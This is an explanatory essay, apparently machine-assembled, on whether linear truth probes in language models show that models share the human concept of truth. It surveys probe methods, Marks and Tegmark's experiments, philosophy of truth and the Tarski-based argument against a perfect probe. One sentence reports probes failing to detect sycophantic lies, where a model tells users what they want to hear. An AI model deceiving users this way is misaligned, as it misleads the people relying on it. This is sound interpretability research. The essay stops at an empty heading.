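# Does a decodable truth feature show that language models share the human concept of truth?

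## What is a truth probe, and what is it said to show?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the statement the model is processing is true. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and most of that text has no labels marking which sentences are true. Even so, since 2022 researchers have built probes that sort simple true statements from false ones with few mistakes in many different models. Some people take these probes as evidence that models acquire human concepts from human text, and that alignment, the task of giving AI systems aims that people can accept, may therefore be easier than many researchers feared.

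Before probes were used to study truth, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* for networks that recognise images. They trained a separate linear classifier on the numbers computed at each layer of a finished network, leaving the network itself unchanged. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell from 94% near the start to 31% near the end. The error fell because deeper layers arrange the information about the picture so that a simple weighted sum can recover it. They cannot add information about the picture, since each layer works only from what the previous ones pass on.

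### From a statement to activations

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a stream in which each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at each token is a running total. Part of each layer, called attention, also brings in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

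The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. If every word and the full stop each count as one token, "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens and produces about a million activations.

A truth probe normally uses only 4,096 of these, from one layer and one token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) follows the usual practice of using the final token, which is always a full stop in its datasets. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token can draw on the whole sentence.

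### Training and scoring a probe

To train a supervised probe, a researcher gathers statements whose truth value is known, runs each through the model, records the vector h at the chosen place, and attaches the label 1 for true or 0 for false. The language model does not change. Training adjusts only a vector of weights w, with one weight for each number in h, and a single offset b. The probe's output is

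p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, with zero giving 0.5. The standard training method, logistic regression, searches for the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible. The resulting w is a direction in activation space, called the truth direction. Moving h along it raises p, while moving h at right angles to it leaves p unchanged.

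A simpler method requires no search. It sets w to the difference between the average activation of the true statements and that of the false ones, then sets b so that the point halfway between the two averages scores zero.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. The numbers below are invented, and the first four statements are the training data.

| Statement | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
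|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (1, 3) | 1 | 0.73 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | (2, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | (0, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | new | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |

The true statements average (2, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so w = (1, 1). The halfway point is (1.5, 1.5), whose weighted sum is 3, so b = −3. For the Toronto statement the calculation is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, which is above 0.5, so the probe correctly classifies it as true. The information is in the direction w, which combines both activations. Neither activation would have been enough alone, because in the training data a 2 in either position occurs only in a false statement.

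Logistic regression finds the same direction on these four points, but the methods can disagree on real activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel interference from the unrelated property, which helps it classify but moves w away from the direction the model uses for truth. The difference of means avoids this tilt if the unrelated property is equally common among true and false statements.

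Researchers score probes by accuracy or by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. In the example, a true training statement can be paired with a false one in four ways, and the true statement scores higher in all four, so AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but with the sign reversed.

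A high AUROC can make a probe look better than it is. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction once on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on 200 new statements in each of 15 models adapted from Qwen3-32B. AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But when the threshold was strict enough to let through only 1% of false statements, the probe recognised a median of just half of the true ones.

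### *The Geometry of Truth*

By 2023 several groups had decoded something like truth from language models' activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small non-linear network on 6,084 labelled sentences about six topics, always testing it on a topic left out of training. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Li and colleagues trained one linear probe for each attention head, a subunit of a layer, on questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, and many were no better than chance. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences containing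 "not", which suggested that the classifiers had learned something other than truth.

Marks and Tegmark tried to settle the question with cleaner data. They wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements, using one template for each set. The sets covered cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings (354 statements), and comparisons of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine (1,980 with "larger than" and 1,980 with "smaller than"). They added versions with "not" and versions that joined two city statements with "and" or "or". For a harder test, they used messier collections from other researchers, the largest with 31,960 statements. They ran the tests on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

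Their main test was to train a probe on one set of statements and apply it unchanged to another. A probe that had only learned which city names go with which countries should fail on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later compared four of the published difference-of-means results with a baseline that uses only the wording of the statements and nothing from the model. Chance is 0.50 throughout.

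| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities, with and without "not" | Spanish words with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top row shows the most impressive result. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary differ in both subject and phrasing, yet a direction learned from one classified 97% of the other correctly. The bottom row is a reason for caution. A large first number goes with truth in "larger than" sentences and with falsehood in "smaller than" sentences, so a classifier that learns this cue from one kind of sentence gets every case of the other kind wrong. The 13B probe did almost as badly. Training on statements together with their opposites removes such cues,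 and Marks and Tegmark found that it generally improved transfer.

Marks and Tegmark also found that probes transfer better in larger models. Plots of the activations suggested why. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface details such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated cleanly, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that models develop more abstract features as they grow. The trend holds on average but not in every case, since the 70B probe did much worse than the 13B probe on negated statements about cities. They also tested only three models, all from one family.

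Further experiments tested whether the probes detect probable text rather than truth, since true sentences are often more probable. The correlation between truth and the 70B model's probability estimate was 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.89 for Spanish statements with "not". Negation can make the probable ending false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets like these, while truth probes often did well.

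The other worry was that the model does not use the direction. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false Spanish statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. They measured the shift on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one, or the reverse. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities, with and without "not", produced shifts of 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. The logistic regression direction produced shifts of only 0.33 and 0.52, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The direction for likely text, which is a poor guide to truth, still produced shifts of 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why.

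The basic finding is not limited to the LLaMA-2 models, which are now long out of date. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examined fourteen small models from six families and again treats truth as something a linear probe can recover. It is less settled how broadly one direction applies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

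### The argument in five steps

The route from these experiments to optimism about alignment runs as follows.

1. A probe separates true statements from false ones.
2. So the model has a feature for truth, meaning that its activations encode that property.
3. That feature is the concept of truth that people have.
4. Models share other human concepts too, values among them.
5. So alignment is largely a matter of directing a model to concepts it already has.

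Marks and Tegmark argue only for the first two claims. Each claim can be false even if all those above it are true, so modest doubts add up. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. If any claim is false, truth probes are no evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

A probe can fail to separate true statements from false ones when the statements or the layer change. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements in Llama-3.1-8B and got nearly perfect scores from layer 4 onwards. On the same kind of statement with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. A single direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

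Even when a probe reliably separates true statements from false ones, the feature it detects may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest it could be "close association", the sense in which Beijing and China belong together. A probe could do very well on plain city statements even if the model encoded only association. Transfer to other topics and to statements with "not" makes this explanation much less likely, but it cannot rule out every property that accompanies truth.

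Marks and Tegmark chose statements that nobody disputes, and they acknowledge that their data cannot separate true statements from ones that are widely believed, or believed by educated people. This matters for whether the feature is the human concept of truth. If the feature tracks belief rather than fact, it will match the truth about capital cities but differ from it wherever people are mistaken.

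Moving from truth to values generalises from one case, and truth may be an unusually favourable one. Azaria and Mitchell point out that representing whether a statement is true helps a model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence is likely to correct the misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to discuss other planets. Encoding values also helps prediction, but writers disagree about values far more than about astronomy. A model could predict what they all write by encoding what each kind of writer approves of, without having any single concept of what is good.

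The final step requires a way to turn a concept into an aim. A person can understand honesty and still commit fraud, and a model could likewise encode human values accurately while its plans served some other end. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding the model's internal concept for the intended target, finding the process by which it searches for plans, and rewiring that process to aim at the concept. *The Plan − 2025 Update* keeps the same outline. As Wentworth states, the proposal assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI ends up with a suitable concept, and that the AI contains a search process that can be redirected. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal terms than "human values", and doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence,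 where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

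## What would it take for a model to share the human concept of truth?

It is hard to test whether a model's truth feature is the human concept of truth without first deciding what having that concept involves. Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a model, or a probe on it, sorts statements into true and false as people do. A printed answer key sorts exam answers perfectly, but it doesn't track the truth, because it would stay the same if the facts changed. A stronger claim is that the model has an internal state that tracks truth, much as a thermometer tracks temperature without having a concept of it. The strongest is that the model has the concept people express with the word "true".

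### Concepts that agree on every tested item

Two concepts can apply to exactly the same items in a test and still differ. One example is truth and consensus truth, which here means what the relevant experts would say is true.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the experts accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Chicago is in Canada. | no | no |
| The continents move. (asked in 1940) | yes | no |
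| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even. | nobody knows | no |
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. | nobody knows | no |

The two concepts would apply to the same statements in a set of ten thousand more about cities, but they differ on the statement that the continents were moving in 1940, which was true although most geologists at the time denied it. They also differ on whether the number of stars is even or odd. At any moment one of the two answers is true, but no astronomer would accept either.

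A larger dataset does not solve this problem. Researchers can label a statement only if they know whether it is true, and they usually know because experts have settled the matter. So the cases that would separate the two concepts are mostly ones nobody can label. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists several properties that coincide with truth on usable datasets, including "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners".

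Philosophers also distinguish a concept from the property it picks out. Wyatt's *Editorial Introduction to 'Truth: Concept Meets Property'* illustrates this with the ordinary concept SIMULTANEOUS and the property of simultaneity. People used the concept for millennia before Einstein showed that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion, so they had the concept while being wrong about the nature of the property. It is also possible to respond to a property without having the concept, as a device can. Even a feature that matched truth on every possible statement would therefore still need to play the same role in the model as the concept of truth plays in human thought.

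### Marks of the ordinary concept

Much modern work on truth starts from a schema that the logician Alfred Tarski made famous:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Any other statement can replace "snow is white". *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) gives the general form as T("φ") ↔ φ, where T stands for "is true" and φ for any sentence. The left side is about a sentence and the right side is about the world, and a person who has the concept of truth can infer either one from the other. A driver who knows that Ann said the bridge is closed, and then learns that what she said is true, can conclude that the bridge is closed and take another road.

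Several other marks of the concept follow from the schema. One is that a statement and its negation must get opposite verdicts, since "Snow is not white" is true if and only if snow is not white, which is the case exactly when "Snow is white" is not true.

The human concept of truth is also independent of opinion. If "true" meant "most people believe it", the schema would become "most people believe that snow is white if and only if snow is white". That holds for snow, but the matching sentence about moving continents was false in 1940, because continents moved and most people didn't believe it. A notion based on opinion can satisfy the schema only if the people in question never make mistakes. With the ordinary concept, everyone can be wrong about something, including the person thinking about it.

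The schema also applies to any subject. People use the same word, "true", for claims about cities, sums and court verdicts, and can say that everything in a book is true without sorting its contents by topic. Finally, truth has a role in inference and action. A valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion, and people who believe it is true that rain is coming pack an umbrella.

Philosophers disagree about what more there is to truth. In *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, Reuter and Brun (2022) describe the two best-known theories. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if its content matches reality. On the coherence theory, it is true if it fits with a particular set of other statements or beliefs. "Snow is white" would then be true because it fits with statements about how snow looks in pictures and how it reflects light. The coherence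 theory is more plausible for "11 is a prime number", which many people think is true because it fits with the axioms of arithmetic. Pluralists accept both theories, typically using correspondence for empirical facts and coherence for mathematics, law or ethics. Deflationists think that "it is true that" adds nothing to a statement, so "It is true that 3 plus 2 equals 5" just means that 3 plus 2 equals 5.

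These disagreements affect what a probe should find if a model shares the human concept. If the deflationists are right, sharing the concept means little more than using the schema competently, and there is no deeper property for a feature to match. If the pluralists are right, a model with separate truth features for arithmetic and geography might be closer to human thought than a model with one truth direction for both. A model's lack of a single truth feature would be evidence against a shared concept only if people have a single concept of truth.

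### Do people share one concept?

Reuter and Brun tested how ordinary speakers use the word "true". In one story, Anne asks Robert whether any of his friends are at a party. Jill had told Robert she would go, so he answers that she is there, but she has changed her plans and is not there. In another, Maria says a certain Rolex is in her safe, unaware that a burglar has taken it. Each of 91 participants read one story and judged whether the answer was true or false. Both answers are false on the correspondence theory, but 59.6% of participants called Robert's answer true and 56.8% called Maria's true.

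These participants may have meant only that the speaker was honest. To check, Reuter and Brun first asked some new participants whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge, and then whether her answer was true. Of these participants, 51.1% still called the answer true, compared with 71.1% of those who weren't asked the first question. The drop fell just short of statistical significance. Reuter and Brun concluded that "true" is ambiguous between correspondence with reality and coherence with the speaker's beliefs. They point out that Tarski wrote in 1944 of "several different concepts which are denoted by one word".

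That result left open whether different people have different concepts or the same person has two. Reuter (2024), in *The Ambiguity of 'True' in English, German, and Chinese*, gave each participant two stories with the same structure. In the party story, 47% called the mistaken answer true. In the sugar story, a student repeated a wrong chemical formula for sugar that her father had told her, and only 13% called her answer true. Across this pair and a similar one, 58 of 159 English speakers called the everyday answer true and the scientific one false. In the party and sugar stories, 34 of 80 German speakers and 37 of 79 Mandarin speakers did the same. Reuter suggests people may switch between senses depending on the stakes, the reliability of the source and the subject.

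But much of the disagreement depends on how the question is worded. In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter (2025) gave 435 English speakers a story of the same kind, followed by one of six questions. The table gives the questions for a version in which Maria says that Tom is at the party, along with the results pooled from two stories.

| Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
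| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

Every participant included in these figures had correctly answered that Tom was not there. Ricciardi and Reuter offer four explanations for the pattern, and the experiment does not show which is right. The word "true" may have two senses, or it may have one sense that always depends on a perspective. People may instead take the speaker's perspective only in cases like this one, out of charity to an honest speaker. Or they may confuse "true" with "truthful".

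Reuter concluded from his results that "It is true that Tom is at the party" has two readings, but his participants had judged Maria's answer, not that sentence. When people were asked about the sentence itself, hardly anyone chose the reading that depends on Maria's beliefs. So people seem to share a concept of truth for statements considered apart from any speaker, at least in simple empirical cases like these. Truth probes are usually applied to statements presented in this way, without a speaker.

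A language model, however, learns from text in which "true" has all these uses, so its features might mix whether a statement is correct with whether the speaker made it in good faith. We could test for this with the party story. A feature that represents truth in the sense that people share should give "Tom is at the party" a low score once the text has revealed that Tom stayed away, no matter how good Maria's reasons were.

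### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a model's internal representation should meet to count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief do not work on it. An economist can test a person's belief by offering a bet on whether a statement is true, but a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. Some critics object that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and in the process humans came to track the truth about many things.

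The conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded verdicts to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. This resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Accuracy is not enough, because rival properties coincide with truth on settled facts. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier test with "not", Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe fell from over 80% accuracy on common facts to between 40% and 60%. Removing every other property that accompanies truth is much harder than adding negations to a dataset.

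Coherence requires the probe's verdicts to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a statement and its negation should get opposite ones. The probe should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If it outputs degrees of confidence, these should obey the rules of probability, so the combination cannot be more probable than either part. Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers, since "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" must get opposite verdicts whichever is true. CCS, the method of Burns and colleagues, relies on this. But statements can fit together without being true, as the statements in a carefully plotted novel do and the opinions of most Westerners more or less do.

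The uniformity condition requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that marked truth for statements about cities and falsehood for statements about numbers would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition partly on practical grounds, because people want to read a model's beliefs in areas where they don't know the answers themselves. They allow that better tools might reveal a uniform representation spread over several layers. Uniformity alone would be weak evidence that a feature represents truth, because a feature that marks statements that often appear in print could also work the same way across every subject.

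The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation as an agent relies on beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and asks a model about two record players, one costing $50 and the other $75. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and the model then recommends the more expensive one, that is evidence of use. But use is hard to establish because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. An honest speaker and a liar both do better with accurate beliefs, but they say different things. Influencing the output is not enough to show use, since Marks and Tegmark could also change a model's answers with the direction that tracks how likely a text is.

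Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions together. In large models, they found strong accuracy but only moderate coherence. Moving activations along the probe's direction reliably changed later behaviour, and training probes on diverse data produced directions that worked across subjects.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives a reason to take the weakness in coherence seriously. It tested how a statement's probe score changes with the sentences before it, including sentences that support or contradict it. It also moved a premise's representation along the probe's direction to see whether the conclusion's score moved too. The probes generally responded to context, but irrelevant text often changed their scores. Irrelevant information sometimes sways people too, so occasional errors would not rule out belief, but frequent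 errors make it less likely that the direction plays the role in inference that truth should.

Even a representation that met all four conditions might not be the concept of truth. A dog that expects food in its bowl has something like a belief, but it does not need the idea that beliefs can be true or false. Similarly, a model could have an internal tag for the statements it accepts without having the concept of truth. A person with the concept can think "some of my beliefs are false", but the tag cannot express this thought because it only marks whether the model currently accepts a statement. To have the thought, a model must represent truth as separate from what anyone accepts, including the model itself.

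Chat models can already use the word "true" competently in some cases. They can discuss whether they might be mistaken, and if told that Ann said the bridge is closed and that what she said is true, they can infer that the bridge is closed. The argument from probes depends on whether the feature that a probe detects contributes to this competence, and training a probe on plain statements about cities does not show that.

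### The Tarski argument against a perfect probe

In July 2026 Abel Jansma, who works on information theory and complex systems, argued in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe could capture truth completely. Jansma considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the probe returns TRUE, the sentence is false, because it states that the probe returns FALSE, and so the probe is wrong. If the probe returns FALSE, the sentence is true, and the probe is wrong again. This holds whether or not the probe is linear and however capable the model is, because the argument only needs a language, such as English, that can describe the probe and its outputs.

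The argument adapts Tarski's undefinability theorem. As Weaver explains, no consistent formal system above a minimal level of expressiveness can contain a predicate T that obeys the schema for every sentence of its own language. If it did, one could construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true". The proof then takes three lines:

1. T("L") ↔ L, by the schema.
2. L ↔ not T("L"), by the construction of L.
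3. So T("L") ↔ not T("L"), which is a contradiction.

Jansma tried the attack on a simple probe for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. After training on 120 labelled sentences, the probe was 94% accurate on 36 new ones. It also scored some harmless self-referring sentences correctly, such as "This sentence is written in English". Its scores on the attack sentences varied for no apparent reason. Jansma presents this only as a toy demonstration, and the logical argument does not depend on it.

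One possible way to avoid the liar paradox is to allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If the liar sentence "This sentence is not true" has the value x, then it should also have the value 1 − x, and x = 1/2 satisfies both. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" still produces a contradiction. If its score is below 0.5, it is correct and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, it is incorrect and should score 0. Ordinary probes do not use this scheme anyway, since an output of 0.5 only marks the boundary between their two classes.

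Jansma's conclusion is correct, but it does little to settle whether models share the human concept of truth. The attack sentence makes any actual probe err, but it doesn't create a contradiction. Once the probe has returned TRUE, anyone who sees the output can tell that the sentence is false. A second probe could also classify the sentence correctly, although it would err on a similar sentence written about itself.

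People have the same limitation. Take the sentence "Ann will never believe this sentence." If Ann ever believes it, it is false, and if she never does, it is true and she has missed it. Nobody would conclude from this that she lacks the concept of truth. People have also struggled with the liar sentence since ancient times, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) recounts.

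The theorem also depends on classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) gives a machine-checked construction of an arithmetic that defines truth for its own full language. It avoids Tarski's result because its logic does not require every sentence to be true or false. A probe that must always return TRUE or FALSE cannot avoid the result this way. A probe that could abstain would avoid misclassifying Jansma's sentence, but would leave a plainly false sentence unclassified.

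The argument does rule out a probe that is right about every sentence anyone could write. Jansma agrees that probes can still be useful, and notes that mathematics has done well despite Tarski's theorem. The theorem also limits what a fair test of the concept can require. Weaver calls it "clearly too strong" to require that a truth predicate obey the schema for every sentence, including sentences about that predicate. Human use of "true" does not meet this requirement consistently either. A model that applied the schema to ordinary statements but had trouble with the liar paradox would resemble people in both respects.

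## What does a successful linear probe establish by itself?

A probe's accuracy on the statements used to train it is almost no evidence, because a linear classifier with thousands of weights can fit nearly any set of labels. In the earlier two-activation example, a straight boundary can separate any three of the four training statements, whichever ones we call true, because their points do not lie on one line. With all four, some labellings become impossible. Suppose we labelled Paris and Hanoi true, and Tokyo and Chicago false. The point (1.5, 1.5) is halfway between Paris (3, 1) and Hanoi (0, 2), and also halfway between Tokyo (1, 3) and Chicago (2, 0). A linear score at a halfway point is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the score at (1.5, 1.5) would have to be both positive and negative.

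A linear probe on d activations can fit any true/false labelling of up to d + 1 statements, provided their activation vectors are in general position, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. To score every true statement 1 and every false one −1, the probe must satisfy one equation per statement, w·h + b = ±1, where h is the statement's activation vector. The unknowns are the d weights in w and the offset b, so there are no more equations than unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution for any labels.

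Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on 80% of each dataset, or about 1,600 of the 1,980 "larger than" sentences. LLaMA-2-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on that model could fit all of these training sentences perfectly even if their labels were random.

Testing the probe on statements held out of training removes this worry. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probe would get about half of the remaining 396 statements right, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. Even a score of 60% would therefore be hard to explain by chance.

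A random split puts the same kinds of statement in the training and test sets. In both, a "larger than" sentence that opens with a number in the nineties is usually true. Held-out accuracy therefore shows that the probe has found a real regularity, but that regularity could be any property that correlates with truth throughout the dataset.

### How much does the wording give away?

Garg's wording-only baseline helps narrow down the candidates. For each of Marks and Tegmark's sets of statements, Garg trained a classifier on words, two-word phrases and short strings of characters, then tested it on held-out statements from the same set.

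| Statements | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 |
| Cities with "not" | 0.45 |
| Spanish words | 0.65 |
| Spanish words with "not" | 0.49 |
| Claims about companies | 0.53 |
| Miscellaneous claims | 0.62 |
| "larger than" | 0.99 |
| "smaller than" | 0.97 |

Chance is about 0.50. The wording of most of these statements is a poor guide to whether they are true, so a probe that does well on statements about cities must be using something the model has added, such as knowledge of geography. But a probe that scores 0.99 on "larger than" sentences has done no better than a classifier that only counts words.

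Garg also measures how much of the available room above the baseline a probe fills:

(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

Probes trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish words achieve 0.94 of the possible improvement in accuracy over wording alone. When probes are trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", and tested on negated statements about Spanish words, their accuracy is 0.96 for the 13B model and 0.99 for the 70B model. Wording alone gives 0.50 on that test, so the probes achieve 0.92 and 0.98 of the possible improvement.

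The formula does not work for transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than", where the baseline gets every statement wrong. The 13B probe's score of 0.07 is still more informative than the 70B probe's 0.55, because a probe that had found nothing would score about 0.50. Neither probe isolated truth when trained only on "larger than" sentences.

Other well-known probing results do worse against this kind of baseline. Garg re-examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but predictions from wording alone were 92% to 98% accurate.

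TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about common misconceptions that Li and colleagues used, has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the collection's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. A classifier using six such surface features picked the true answer from a pair 68.9% of the time without using the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reached 79.6% on a multiple-choice version with a simple decision tree, also without the question. A single probe that Li and colleagues trained on all the attention heads together classified individual answers with 84.4% accuracy. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but style could account for a good part of the probe's accuracy.

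A wording baseline can rule out only cues that a classifier could learn from the training sentences. The model could still encode how strongly it associates Paris with France, or how probable a sentence is, because both depend on what the model learned from its own training text.

### Does the probe add anything to the model's answers?

Li and colleagues reported that on LLaMA-7B, their probe's accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's generated answers. A gap that large suggests that the model has information about truth that it does not express, but the two tasks are not equally hard. A probe can be right about half the time by guessing whether a given answer is true, while a model that has to compose an answer is much less likely to be right by chance.

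*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared two older models, GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, more closely with linear probes on their last layers, using the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. For GPT-J, the probe was much more accurate than the model on a set of factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%), but only slightly more accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions (62.5% against 61.8%). Most disagreements arose when the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors.

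The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, which the models were not given. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the factual claims, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on the yes-or-no questions.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a model's activations can contain information missing from its answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument left out of its training.

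The model's output already contained most of this information. A language model scores every possible next token. The difference between the scores for YES and NO separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but YES always had the higher score. Subtracting one constant from the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt worked almost as well. In the 8B model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

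Other comparisons favour the activations. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ranked candidate answers along a direction computed from 50 labelled questions, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This outperformed ranking answers by the probability of their text, by up to 32 percentage points on factual multiple-choice questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But the probability of a text also depends on its length and phrasing, so ranking by probability can understate how well the model's output identifies correct answers. The style of TruthfulQA's answers may also account for part of the larger gain.

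In *Inside-Out* (2025), a linear probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than scores based on the model's output did. Villuri and colleagues put the relative improvement at 40%. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The gain was smaller in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), where adding activations to information from the output raised the AUROC for spotting errors by 0.0016 to 0.0596.

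Activations sometimes hold information that the answers lack, but a large gap between the probe and the answers can also mean that researchers prompted the model poorly. A small gap does not count against a shared concept of truth, because the probe and the answers should mostly agree if the model bases its answers on a truth feature. They would also agree if the model computed its answers without using that feature.

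### Present or used

A linear probe can rely on information that the model does not use. Suppose that two activations both rise when a statement is true, but the next layer uses only the first. A probe would put weight on both. Holding the second constant would make the probe less accurate but would not change the model's behaviour.

A probe's accuracy, however high, can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, so researchers intervene. They change the activations at some layer, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe reads and measured the effect on the model's performance. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

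### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

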